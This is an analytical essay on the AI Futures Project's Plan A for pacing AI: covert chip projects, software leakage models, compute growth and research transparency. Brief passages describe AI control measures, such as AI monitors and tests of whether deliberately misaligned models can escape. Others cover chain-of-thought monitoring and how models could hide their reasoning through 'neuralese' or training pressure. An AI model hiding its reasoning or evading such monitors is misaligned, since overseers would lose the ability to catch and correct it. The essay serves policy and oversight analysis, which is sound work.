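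Estimates of how well all this would work are little more than informed guesses. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement gave a probability of over 70% that espionage would uncover a covert project, at least in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100e. It expects lie detectors and better verification technology to make everybody confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, but nobody has yet invented a lie detector reliable enough for that. Overall, it gives a covert project about a 10% chance of building AI at the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and the deal itself about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously decaying by then.

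A hidden stock of chips also shrinks if the project can't replace the ones that fail. The same commenter believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use. The interruptions that Meta recorded while training Llama 3.1 suggest a somewhat lower failure rate, at most about 9% of chips a year. At either rate, a project could lose a large part of its hardware over a decade, while legitimate developers replaced theirs with better chips.

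### A worked model of leakage

The following example illustrates how leaked software could make up for a shortage of chips, but it is not a forecast. Legitimate developers start with half the world's stock, or 100 million H100e. This is 200 times the covert project's 500,000, a gap of 2.3 OOMs. Both sides start with the same software and use the same share of their chips for training. The covert project keeps the same hardware throughout and does no research of its own.

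The question is how long the covert project takes to reach the effective compute that legitimate developers had at the start. Its chips are fixed, so its software has to become 200 times as efficient:

t = log₁₀(R) / (ℓ × g)

Here t is the time in years, R is the initial ratio of compute (200), g is the rate at which legitimate developers improve their software, in OOMs a year, and ℓ is leakage, the share of that improvement that reaches the covert project.

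Suppose legitimate software improves sixfold a year, as in Ho and colleagues' benchmark estimate, and leakage is 80%. Sixfold is 0.78 OOMs, so the covert project's software gains 0.62 OOMs a year, or about 4.2-fold. At that rate, the project closes a gap of 2.3 OOMs in about 3.7 years. If legitimate developers slow their software progress to a quarter of that rate in OOMs, or about 1.6-fold a year, closing the same gap takes about 14.8 years.

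The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Years if legitimate software improves 6× a year | Years if it improves 1.6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 14.8 |
| Leakage of 67% | 4.4 | 17.7 |
| Leakage of 47% | 6.3 | 25.2 |
| Leakage of 14% | 21.1 | 84.5 |
| Leaked methods work less well at small scale | 6.9 | 27.5 |
| Hidden stock of 1.5 million H100e | 2.9 | 11.7 |
| Target has 30 times the covert project's compute, not 200 | 2.4 | 9.5 |
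| Half the hidden chips fail every five years | 4.1 | 24.1 |
| Covert research adds 0.15 OOMs a year | 3.0 | 7.5 |

The three lower leakage rates are the AI Futures Project's guesses for public research, for a guarded facility that researchers can leave, and for one that they can't. The time the covert project takes to reach its target is inversely proportional to the leakage rate, so halving that rate has the same effect as halving the rate of software progress. By contrast, if every method takes a year to leak, the project reaches its target one year later, whatever the other numbers are.

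Scale dependence is harder to model. The figures in the table use Forethought's comparison of doubling times, which were 7 months when compute grew and 13 months at a fixed, small scale. This difference nearly doubles the time the covert project needs. That probably overstates the effect, because Forethought's fixed scale was 10^18 FLOP and the covert project could do a training run a billion times larger. At that size, it would get nearly the full benefit of the transformer and of Chinchilla training. It would mainly miss methods that help only in still larger runs, such as those legitimate developers might discover as they approached the 10^32 FLOP of "AI 2040".

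The number of hidden chips matters less when software improves quickly. Tripling the stock to 1.5 million H100e then saves the covert project about nine months, because software progress would have made up a threefold difference in that time. When software improves slowly, it saves about three years. Accurate counting and thorough searches are therefore more valuable under an agreement that also restrains software progress.

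The choice of target makes a similar difference. The 100 million H100e are all the chips used for AI research and development worldwide, more than any single company has. The AI Futures Project says elsewhere that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading laboratories had before the deal. To match one leading laboratory instead of the whole industry, the covert project needs 2.4 years in the fast case and 9.5 in the slow one.

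The least realistic assumption is that the covert project does no research of its own, particularly if legitimate software is moving slowly. A state with good researchers wouldn't just wait for other people's papers. The AI Futures Project imagines a covert project with 100,000 GPUs that improves its algorithms by an OOM or two between 2030 and 2040. The midpoint is 0.15 OOMs a year, about as much as the project gains from leaks when legitimate developers progress 1.6-fold a year. Adding the two halves the covert project's time to 7.5 years. The sum somewhat overstates its progress, since some of its discoveries would duplicate what it was about to learn from leaks. Slowing legitimate research can't remove the contribution from the project's own research, which might grow if AI systems could do much of the work.

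In "AI 2040", the pause is fully in place in early 2030, while superintelligence arrives in 2031 in its racing scenario. A reader calculated that the covert project would get there only around 2044, and asked why it should take more than ten years to do one year's work. This model helps to answer that question.

The AI Futures Project replied that compute drives progress and the covert project has very little of it. In the model, that one year was a year of work with 200 times as many chips as the covert project has. The covert project first has to gain 2.3 OOMs to reach the point where the others stopped. If the missing year would have increased effective compute another 15-fold, it has to gain 1.2 OOMs more. Gaining all 3.5 OOMs takes about 5.6 years if software progress is fast and 22 if it is slow. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project's more detailed model gives more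 than a decade, an estimate consistent with a slowdown in software progress and some covert research.

These numbers don't justify much confidence in any particular date. Effective compute is an imperfect measure of capability, and a project with few chips may be unable to run enough experiments to get some leaked methods working. But the difference between the two columns is large under every assumption in the table, and it is the main quantitative reason for the policy of slowing software progress.

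### Absolute thresholds and relative leads

A project that reaches the old frontier is still behind, because the frontier has moved. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of better software. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given level of performance, which spreads existing capabilities to smaller developers. The performance effect is that everyone who adopts the better methods gets a better model from the compute they already have, which helps the largest developers reach new capabilities first.

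In the worked example, the covert project falls further behind legitimate developers but still becomes able to train a model as good as the best one from the start of the agreement. It reaches that point when it has made its software 200 times as efficient. By then, legitimate developers have made theirs about 750 times as efficient, because a fifth of their progress, measured in OOMs, never leaked. Their lead in effective compute has therefore grown from 200-fold to 750-fold, even without new chips. If they also doubled their chips every year, the lead after 3.7 years would be nearly 10,000-fold.

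Whether this is reassuring depends on the danger. Some dangers begin at an absolute threshold of capability. If a model can help its owner design a biological weapon, better models elsewhere don't make the weapon less deadly, though they may help other people develop a vaccine. Superintelligence that its developers can't control is the extreme case, since it would be dangerous no matter how many chips everybody else had.

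The access effect determines when a project of a given size crosses such a threshold. Suppose that at the start of the agreement, a training run of fixed length needs 100 million H100e to produce a capability, and that leakage is 80%. After four OOMs of leaked progress, it needs 10,000 H100e, about the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. That happens in 6.4 years if legitimate software improves sixfold a year, and in 25.7 years if it improves 1.6-fold. Koopmanschap and Barten call the level of compute at which a policy stops working its enforcement breaking point. On these assumptions, an agreement that let software improve at its recent pace would reach that point for satellite detection well before 2040.

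Other dangers depend on how a project's AI compares with its rivals'. A country that hopes to win a war or dominate the world economy with secret AI needs a system better than its rivals have, or at least comparable. In cybersecurity, defenders with a stronger model can find and repair weaknesses before an attacker with a weaker one discovers them. Pilz, Heim and Brown see the period when only the largest developers have a capability as an opportunity to prepare defences.

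Even if a covert project matched an old frontier model, its few chips would let it run only a small fraction of the copies that legitimate developers could. Its engineers might have one excellent AI assistant each, while engineers at those developers had hundreds each.

By this reasoning, the AI Futures Project thinks a covert project with 100,000 GPUs wouldn't gain much geostrategic advantage under Plan A, where AI elsewhere is advanced and plentiful. The same project might gain an advantage under Plan S, the full shutdown that "AI 2040" describes as an alternative, because nobody else would be advancing AI. A total ban therefore gives up the protection of a lead over covert projects, although it would also leave them less published software to use.

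Comparisons of effective compute can mislead because, under Plan A, legitimate developers would deliberately use less than their full capacity to advance AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, they would stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human geniuses and spend around ten years making AI safe. A covert project would not be bound by that limit, so it could build a more capable system with a hundredth of the effective compute if it continued after the others stopped.

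The lead would then be a reserve, useful only if governments learned of the violation. They could then lift the ceiling and overtake the covert project, probably quickly, but they would give up the caution they had made the agreement to secure. Detection would therefore matter throughout the agreement, not just at the start, since a project that escaped the first search would become more dangerous every year.

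### The possibility of an AI paradigm that needs little compute

The worked model assumes that software improves steadily. Steven Byrnes, who thinks that language-model algorithms have improved more slowly than most estimates suggest, expects the real danger to come from a different paradigm that learns more like the brain and needs far less compute. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement cited him in arguing that Plan A relies too much on controlling large data centres. The commenter thought that if researchers can keep communicating freely, they may well discover and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhumanly capable on modest hardware.

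In the model, such a discovery would produce a sudden jump in software progress rather than a gradual rise. A method that cut the compute requirement 200-fold would bring the covert project to the old frontier as soon as the project learned to use it, so the slowdown in ordinary software progress would not have delayed the project.

The human brain is the main reason to take the idea seriously, because it learns from far less text than a language model and runs on about 20 watts. By one rough estimate, which could be wrong by orders of magnitude, the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, about the rated speed of one H100. Over twenty years, that adds up to 6 × 10^23 operations. A stock of 500,000 H100e running at 40% of its rated speed could perform that many in under an hour.

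This comparison leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth, and a learning algorithm might not be able to compress twenty years of experience into an hour. Nobody knows how to write such an algorithm. But if one existed, a covert project would have many times more hardware than it needed, and so would many companies and universities.

The most common reply is that breakthroughs of this kind are rare. Researchers have tried to imitate the brain for decades, and few of their ideas have produced a sudden large improvement at much less than frontier compute. Nothing in Plan A would obviously make one more likely, unless neuroscience revealed how the brain works. This argument is reasonable for the next year or two, but weaker for an agreement that has to last more than ten years, during which AI systems as capable as top experts would be working on science, including neuroscience.

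Another commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion largely dismissed the danger from small laboratories, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. That figure is close to the 88% of reconstructed gains that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to the transformer and Chinchilla training. But this doesn't rebut Byrnes's argument, because their study covers methods that developers adopted for language models while compute was growing quickly, and such methods would be expected to benefit from growing compute. The study contains no evidence about a paradigm whose main advantage would be not needing scale.

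The history of the transformer supports both sides to some extent. A small group invented it with very little compute, but it took several more years of growth in compute to produce anything like today's models. Byrnes's scenario requires a method that takes little compute both to discover and to use at a dangerous level of capability. AI researchers have discovered important methods with little compute several times, but reaching a dangerous level of capability with so little would be new, at least for general abilities.

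Defenders of Plan A also point out that it doesn't rely on chips alone, because it would slow algorithmic research through regulation. Regulators could slow research at large companies, whose experiments run in monitored data centres, but they would have much more trouble slowing a few theorists who needed only a small machine.

A new paradigm would also weaken the protection that comes from having more compute. Legitimate developers could use the new method on 200 times as many chips as the covert project, but the agreement would forbid them to build superintelligence with it, and the covert project would ignore that ban. One participant in the discussion noted that if the American and Chinese governments both had an extremely efficient algorithm for superintelligence, either could run it without the other's knowledge. The agreement would then depend on both governments being too frightened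 of the result to run it.

Nobody has a good way to estimate the probability of such a discovery, and past rates of software progress are little help. A discovery seems unlikely in any given year, but the chance of one grows the longer an agreement lasts. If it happened, the number of hidden chips would hardly matter, and the only useful controls would be on who learned the method and what they did with it.

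## The case for advancing through compute while slowing software

A covert project can adopt a published training method, but it can't easily obtain another million chips. The AI Futures Project built Plan A around this difference. Under the plan, AI keeps improving, mostly through larger training runs that a project with few chips can't copy.

### The argument and its premises

The argument assumes that AI should keep improving. The AI Futures Project wants companies in several countries to be "scaling slowly and safely together towards superintelligence". One reason is that it hopes to use AI systems as capable as top human experts for research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Another is that governments are more likely to keep an agreement that makes their countries richer. Anyone who rejects both reasons would do better to halt progress in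 both compute and software.

If AI is going to improve, the choice between compute and software depends on what a covert project can obtain. "AI 2040" says that once researchers discover a new paradigm, covert projects will get it, and "there's no way to undo that". The spread of the transformer and of reasoning models supports this for methods that can be described in a paper, but less so for large datasets and unwritten know-how. Plan A would also publish nearly all AI research, so it would cause some of the leakage it guards against.

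Chips look much easier to control. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. They also estimate that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The main evidence against this view is the chip smuggling that Epoch AI documented, but those smugglers evaded export controls, not inspectors with access to Chinese data centres.

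In Plan A's cheating scenario, a covert project would have 500,000 hidden H100e, one for every 200 that legitimate developers used for research and development. If the two governments control the chip factories, the project can't buy enough chips to close that gap, so it depends on better software. Legitimate developers can therefore deny it most of its progress by advancing through more chips instead of better software.

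This reasoning is sound if the newly made chips also stay under control and growth in compute does not speed up software research, but neither condition is guaranteed.

### The rules for chips and software

The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of chips. Astral Codex Ten describes a system in which factories sell only to licensed customers and all chips, old and new, go to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side can send auditors. Existing companies would still train the models. Rodriguez and Cox write that each country would regulate its own companies and that the other countries could check what they were doing.

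The governments would also set a ceiling on capability, which both would raise together and at the same rate. The plan has separate rules for software because a ceiling doesn't favour either source of progress, and companies could reach it with better methods on the chips they already had. The countries in the agreement, called the Consortium, would see each other's AI research, discuss anything that worried them and sometimes agree to ban it. They would also steer companies so that most of the improvement came from training compute.

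Some software work would continue, preferably on software that is hard to use elsewhere, such as designs fitted to particular chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, do 4-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, while the H100 has no hardware for it. A method for training with 4-bit numbers could therefore nearly double training speed on a Blackwell chip without helping a covert project that uses H100s. The case for continuing work on training environments is weaker, because a spy could copy them.

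Publishing research would also give companies less reason to fund the search for new paradigms and more reason to spend on compute. A company couldn't keep a new algorithm to itself long enough to profit much from it, but it would still have exclusive use of its chips.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the AI Futures Project's plan details how to make compute visible but has no procedure for making decisions. This is a bigger problem for software than for chips. The governments can set a numerical limit on chips and verify it. To ban a software method, they have to agree on what it does, how dangerous it is and whether the ban covers slightly different methods. Either country could delay a decision on a method that helps its own companies.

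### How fast compute would grow

In the scenario, the compute stock grows by about 0.7 OOMs (fivefold) a year from 2030 to 2033, then by 0.1 to 0.3 OOMs a year. The faster rate is about the same as the recent growth in the training compute of the largest models. Three years at that rate would multiply the stock by about 126. If the stock started at 200 million H100e, the scenario's figure for early 2029, it would reach about 25 billion.

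The numbers are roughly consistent with the training run of 10^32 FLOP that "AI 2040" describes for 2035. A run of that size would occupy about 29 billion H100e for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed. It would need a vast expansion of factories and power stations. In the scenario, AI systems make this possible by doing much of the economy's work. If the economy grew more slowly, compute would have to grow more slowly too, and the plan would deliver less progress or rely more on software.

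Requiring "most" progress to come from compute is a weaker rule than it sounds while compute is growing this fast. In the table, progress means growth in effective compute, in OOMs. The last column assumes software gains 0.2 OOMs (about 1.6-fold) a year, the slow rate in the earlier calculation of how leaks help a covert project.

| Growth in compute a year | Software growth that would contribute an equal share | Compute's share if software gains 0.2 OOMs a year |
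|---|---|---|
| 0.7 OOMs (5×) | 5× | 78% |
| 0.3 OOMs (2×) | 2× | 60% |
| 0.1 OOMs (1.3×) | 1.3× | 33% |

From 2030 to 2033, software could improve almost fivefold every year and compute would still provide most of the progress. Several estimates put today's rate of software progress below that, so a rule requiring compute to provide most of the progress might not slow software at all in the years when it mattered most. After 2033 the rule could become very strict, because at the lowest rate of compute growth even slow software progress would break it. A direct limit on the yearly gain in software efficiency would work better, although inspectors would need a reliable way to measure that gain.

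Rodriguez and Cox describe a cap-and-trade scheme for compute that would hold growth to one doubling a year, the top of the range for the period after 2033. Governments would fix the total and companies would trade permits within it, so that compute could go to those that value it most.

A larger stock of chips also makes small failures of control more serious. If 0.1% of 25 billion H100e went missing, a covert project would gain 25 million, fifty times the stock it started with. Losing even one part in 50,000 of the new production would double the project's hidden hardware. New chips are easier to control than old ones because auditors can follow them from the factory, but no control system for a mass-produced good has had to keep losses that low. Each new chip would also be equivalent to many H100s, so a thief would need to take fewer.

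### Keeping software slow while compute grows

In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, experiments drive software progress, so if experimental compute grows fivefold a year along with everything else, software keeps improving at its old pace. That is a problem for a plan to slow software while compute keeps growing.

The governments could avoid this by limiting experiments separately. In the model, cutting software progress to a quarter of its usual rate, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), means limiting growth in experimental compute to 0.175 OOMs a year instead of 0.7, or about 1.5-fold instead of fivefold. After three years, total compute would have grown 126-fold but experimental compute only 3.4-fold. If experiments had started with a third of all compute, their share would have fallen to less than 1%.

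That limit might be enforceable, because large experiments would run in monitored data centres. But regulators would have to tell experiments apart from ordinary training and use, and companies would have an incentive to blur the distinction. Researchers would also learn something about which methods work at scale from the final training runs, even if those runs didn't count as experiments.

Whitfill and colleagues' main model leaves out researchers, and Plan A would add a huge number of them. Astral Codex Ten describes millions to billions of AI systems at the level of top human geniuses. Many would work on alignment, which is hard to separate from work on capability. For example, OpenAI presented InstructGPT as alignment research in 2022. It was a version of GPT-3 trained on human judgements to follow instructions, and the training also made it more useful to people. Raters preferred the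 answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Some readers of "AI 2040" go further and doubt that anyone could run so many expert-level AI systems for years without producing superintelligence. The AI Futures Project answers that all research on legal chips would be open to inspection, and that monitoring would stop covert projects from using the legal AI systems as researchers. These measures may prevent a secret intelligence explosion, but they do less about thousands of permitted discoveries that each slightly reduce the compute needed for training. A covert project could read about those discoveries the next day.

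### Setting the pace

The plan could move only as fast as safety allowed. Astral Codex Ten explains that it would initially rely on "control", which means keeping AI systems where they can't do serious damage even if they try, rather than on the systems having the right goals. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch them and report suspicious behavior to human monitors. Developers would also deliberately create misaligned models under tight security to test whether they could escape. The governments could raise the ceiling on AI capability as long as these precautions still worked at the new level. Control would not contain a superintelligence, so the ceiling would go no higher than about the level of top human experts until alignment research had produced something better.

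Going slowly has its own dangers. A covert project gets more time to catch up, and the deal gets more time to break down. The plan works only if

safety time < covert time and safety time < deal lifetime

where safety time is how long the alignment research takes, covert time is how long a covert project needs to build a dangerous system, and deal lifetime is how long the agreement survives. Slower software lengthens covert time. In the earlier calculation, cutting legitimate software progress to a quarter raised the time to reach the old frontier from 3.7 years to 14.8. Growth in legitimate compute doesn't shorten that time unless some of the new chips escape or the extra compute produces new software.

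How long the deal lasts is the harder constraint. According to Astral Codex Ten, the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project gives Plan A about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously decaying before 2040. If that risk is spread evenly from 2029, it is about 6% a year, and the deal has about a 40% chance of surviving 14.8 years. So with software under control, the deal is more likely to fail than to be overtaken by a covert project. Slowing software further would gain little unless the governments also found ways to make the deal last.

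Hardware would keep improving even if software slowed. If computing power per dollar kept growing 1.5-fold a year, a given amount of compute would cost about 1/58 as much after ten years. Joint control of chip factories could keep cheap chips away from covert projects for a while, but legitimate developers' purchases would still fund research into better chips. Astral Codex Ten suggests that stopping hardware progress entirely could require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown, and favors finishing the safety work before that progress matters.

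One reason to hurry, unrelated to chips, is that AI might help prevent nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and every year of delay leaves those risks in place. Astral Codex Ten considers them small next to the danger from AI over five years, but expects them to matter relatively more as alignment research reduces that danger. In its view, these risks would allow a delay of decades but not centuries, which makes them the loosest of the limits on delay.

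### The lead that a pause uses up

Readers of the plan objected that while legitimate developers paused below the ceiling, a covert project could catch up with them. The pause would give time for safety research, but it would use up the whole lead that made pausing possible.

The AI Futures Project replied that this follows only if nobody can find a covert project once it has started. It expects better verification technology to make both governments confident by 2040 that none exists.

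The reply depends on technology that might not arrive, but part of it holds without that technology. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of finding a covert project each year. The project then has about a 44% chance of staying hidden for 3.7 years and less than a 4% chance of staying hidden for 14.8. Slower software gives inspectors more years to search, so they don't need a high chance of success in any one year. The calculation assumes that the chance is the same every year and that each year's search is independent. A project that has survived five years may be unusually well hidden, so the true benefit is smaller.

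Another version of the objection concerns the lead of American companies over Chinese ones. If both countries stop at the same ceiling, the country that is behind reaches it later and the lead disappears. The plan openly includes this outcome. The AI Futures Project describes a scenario that "allows dozens of companies globally to catch up to the frontier", and according to Astral Codex Ten, an enforced tie is one reason China might agree to the deal. Losing the lead is a real disadvantage for the United States. If the agreement collapsed after several years, dozens of companies might be able to attempt superintelligence instead of a few, and better verification would not change that.

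### Readable reasoning as a reason to prefer compute

Another argument for advancing through compute is that it keeps AI systems easier to oversee. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps they take before answering. A person or another AI system can read those steps and sometimes catch a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. Astral Codex Ten includes this monitoring among Plan A's safeguards and argues that without a race, companies would have no reason to rush towards reasoning that nobody can read.

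Today's transformers process their input through a fixed number of layers and then produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. If a problem takes more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write intermediate results as text and read them back. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits of information, whereas the model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. A design that fed those numbers straight back into the model could carry far more information from one step to the next. The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, "AI 2027", described such a design as a breakthrough and called its unreadable output "neuralese".

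Replacing a model's written reasoning with neuralese, internal vectors that people can't read directly, would be software progress, and it would make oversight worse. A government could avoid this by holding designs fixed while letting training runs grow. Making a model larger also adds few reasoning steps that it can do without writing them down, because the number of layers limits those steps. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 but only twice as many layers.

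But larger models also get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Plan A's six authors, measured this in December 2025 with easy mathematics problems that models had to answer immediately. He estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve, half the time, problems that would take a good school mathematician about three and a half minutes, and that the length of problem models could solve this way had been doubling about every nine months. An AI system estimated the human working times, so the exact figure is uncertain. The trend also reflects both larger models and better training, so it is hard to say how much of it comes from compute.

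*Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI researchers published in the same month, provides more direct evidence. It tested how well a monitor could predict a model's behavior from its chain of thought. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it took more computation to run. So compute seems to help oversight when developers use it for longer written reasoning, but may harm oversight when they use it for a bigger model that needs less writing.

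OpenAI then reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. This is evidence against assuming that reasoning will stay readable as models improve. It is unclear from this whether compute or software caused the change, because a new flagship changes both. OpenAI also built Astra in a competitive market, which Plan A would remove. The oversight argument is a good reason to ban unreadable designs but only a weak reason to prefer compute in general. Requiring readable reasoning before raising the ceiling would address the problem more directly than regulating where progress comes from.

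### Proposals in 2026 to pace AI research

Plan A is one of several proposals from 2026 for slowing AI. Most of the others also constrain software more than chips, but their main reason is the risk of a software intelligence explosion, with leaks a lesser concern.

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees of AI companies, called on governments to pace the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined the letter's claims and set out a narrower policy. Fist, Khan and colleagues propose in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the government define thresholds at which automated AI research becomes likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

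Pacing automated research would slow software while letting companies keep buying chips. Fist and colleagues list broad bans on new data centres among the badly reasoned policies that a public backlash might produce. They are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, and how much automated research would speed up AI. Most of their recommendations are therefore preparations, such as giving the government more information about automated research and developing the technology to verify an international agreement.

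Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI systems are already starting to improve AI across the industry. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, but evaluators alone don't slow anything. Invesco's investor note *Are we slowing down AI progress?* says the proposed slowdown is aimed particularly at AI systems improving themselves, and questions how serious the companies are. Slowing this self-improvement would mainly slow software, but companies that coordinated on the overall pace might also agree to smaller training runs.

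The United States could also limit the compute that its companies use for development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China would be less likely to take the lead than critics of such limits usually assume. It estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. Following that work therefore cuts their lag by about half, and it would help them less if American progress slowed.

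Additional compute also brings diminishing gains in capability, so giving some up reduces capability less than it seems to. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a company that halves its training compute once falls back by about three months, or half of a six-month lead. If it also halved its experimental compute, it would develop new software more slowly, so the loss would keep growing. ChinaTalk expects such restrictions to use up much of the American lead but not all of it.

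ChinaTalk also considers holding finished models back for longer before release. If learning from American models is worth six months of progress to Chinese developers, a six-month delay would deprive them of about six months of newer models to learn from. American laboratories would continue to improve their systems internally, so the delay would not slow software progress or compute scaling at the frontier. It would slow the spread of capability to others, which is one purpose of holding back software under Plan A.

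| Proposal | What it would slow | Source of progress most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Research on new algorithms, within a joint ceiling | Software |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Frontier AI development | Depends on the government's method |
| Amodei's essay | AI systems improving AI, and perhaps the overall pace | Mainly software |
| Fist and colleagues | The riskiest automated research, beyond a threshold | Software |
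| Limits on American compute | Training runs and experiments | Compute, and software indirectly |
| Longer delays before release | Copying by competitors | Neither at the frontier |

A pacing agreement also needs a way to measure pace. According to *AI #196*, from the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how the perplexity of its pre-trained models had improved over time, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed perplexity as a measure of pace. Perplexity is another way of expressing test loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

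Perplexity falls when a developer adds compute and when it improves its methods, so a limit on how fast it may fall would restrain total progress but let each company choose between the two. That isn't enough for Plan A, because a covert project gains from other developers' better methods and hardly at all from their added compute. But inspectors who also knew a model's training compute could estimate how much its software had improved, and a limit on software would need that estimate. All companies would have to test their models on the same unseen text. The measure would also miss most of what happens after pre-training, so a regulator who looked only at perplexity might have recorded no progress between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

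## Whether software research should be published or restricted

Under the deal in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, governments would slow software research, partly because discoveries reach covert projects, but companies would have to publish nearly all of that research. The AI Futures Project guesses that publication would cause about two-thirds of algorithmic progress to leak. Combining the two policies makes sense only if publication improves regulation enough to outweigh the help it gives covert projects.

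### What companies would publish

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* details the AI Futures Project's policy of "total research transparency". Companies would do their research in special data centres, each with two databases. One, which nobody could read directly, would hold the model weights, some of the training data and some training settings. The other would hold everything else, including code, prompts and the AI systems' written reasoning.

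Anyone could request material from the second database, for example by having an AI system search it and write a short report on a line of research. Users would bid for the limited outgoing bandwidth, and whatever they obtained would also go into a free public archive. The public could also buy computing time in these data centres and experiment on partly trained models, with the same access as the company's own researchers.

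Customers would use finished models in separate data centres, where most of their conversations would stay private. AI systems doing dangerous work, such as building chip-making equipment or conducting research relevant to engineered pandemics, would have to keep logs.

### Why Plan A favours publication

The AI Futures Project considers poor regulation a greater danger than covert projects. Governments would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, which algorithms to ban and whether a company's safety case (its argument that a system is safe enough) is sound. If research stayed secret, the only experts with current information would work for the companies being regulated. Rival companies could audit each other, but they would all have an interest in avoiding strict industry-wide rules. If research were published, academics and other outsiders could also check the evidence, and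 judges could see whether a regulator had treated a company fairly.

Publication would also make abuses of power harder. A company or government could secretly train an AI system to favour its own interests, which might later advise ministers or run much of the economy. If every training step were on public record, outsiders would have a good chance of finding this out. As Rodriguez and Cox report, Kokotajlo argued in an interview that people deserve to know exactly what values a company is giving its giant army of AIs.

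The United States and China would need to inspect each other's research anyway, to confirm that neither was breaking the agreement. Publishing it would let many more people inspect it. A company planning a forbidden training run might learn what a few government auditors usually check, but it couldn't predict every analysis that outsiders would run on its logs.

The last main reason to publish is that it would weaken the incentive to race for better algorithms. Companies race now because a secret algorithm gives them an advantage over competitors. The AI Futures Project gives the example of neuralese, or unreadable internal reasoning, which each company has a reason to research in case a competitor gets there first. If all of them could see each other's work, a company would know that nobody else was making a serious attempt, and would gain little from making one itself. If the government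 audited companies confidentially instead, a company might still hope to keep the advantage, and would then have a reason to persuade its auditors that neuralese was safe.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges two problems besides leaks. Companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, such as tests for misbehaviour, because they couldn't hide the results. The leading companies and much of the American executive branch would also probably oppose the policy.

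### Cotra's assessment

Ajeya Cotra of METR assessed the policy on the blog Planned Obsolescence in July 2026, soon after she ran a months-long investigation of the risk that AI companies lose control of their systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. Her account of the investigation is the best evidence in this debate of how partial transparency works in practice.

METR had to explain in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to the risk of misaligned AI, so it had to choose its arguments before it knew the facts. It could ask whether a company's models used neuralese (all four companies said they didn't), but it couldn't ask open-ended questions such as how the company trained its models. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything. For months, only a small group inside METR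 could discuss the material. When a wider group saw it, they raised considerations that METR had missed. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

Cotra argues that with total transparency, outside scientists wouldn't need to know beforehand which facts would matter, and they could discuss their ideas with anyone from the first day. Enforcement would also become much easier. Many companies say they avoid putting too much training pressure on their models' chains of thought, because that might teach a model to hide its reasoning. This promise is vague, and several companies have accidentally broken it. Outsiders who could see the training could notice a violation without a precise rule, and researchers at competing companies would have the expertise and motive to point it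 out.

Cotra calls the policy "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system of outside auditors, which is what METR works on. She is especially keen on placing evaluators inside companies.

Her assessment is about oversight and doesn't cover the benefit to covert projects. It also supports a measure short of publication, because auditors who had full access and could ask any question would avoid several of METR's difficulties. Thomas Larsen described such a system on *Buying Into the Singularity*, a Reserve podcast hosted by the company's chief executive, Nevin Freeman. Government experts and independent assessors would see everything inside a company and report publicly on the risks.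 Larsen wants the access to be compulsory, because companies that grant it voluntarily can press assessors for favourable reports. He regards this system as a minimum and prefers full publication.

Confidential access would also suit governments that want to keep their lead. Fist and colleagues recommend giving the American government and public more visibility into automated AI research, but they also recommend extending the American lead over China. Publishing the methods would make that lead harder to extend.

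### Whether publication would slow research

Readers of the plan doubted that publication would do much to weaken the race. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one argued that the plan neglected the advantage of being first. A company that discovers a method can use it at once, while competitors have to notice it, understand it and train a model with it. DeepSeek took ten weeks to preview a rival to OpenAI's o1 without seeing the method. If the code and experiments were public, competitors might catch up faster, but a lead of a few weeks could still win customers.

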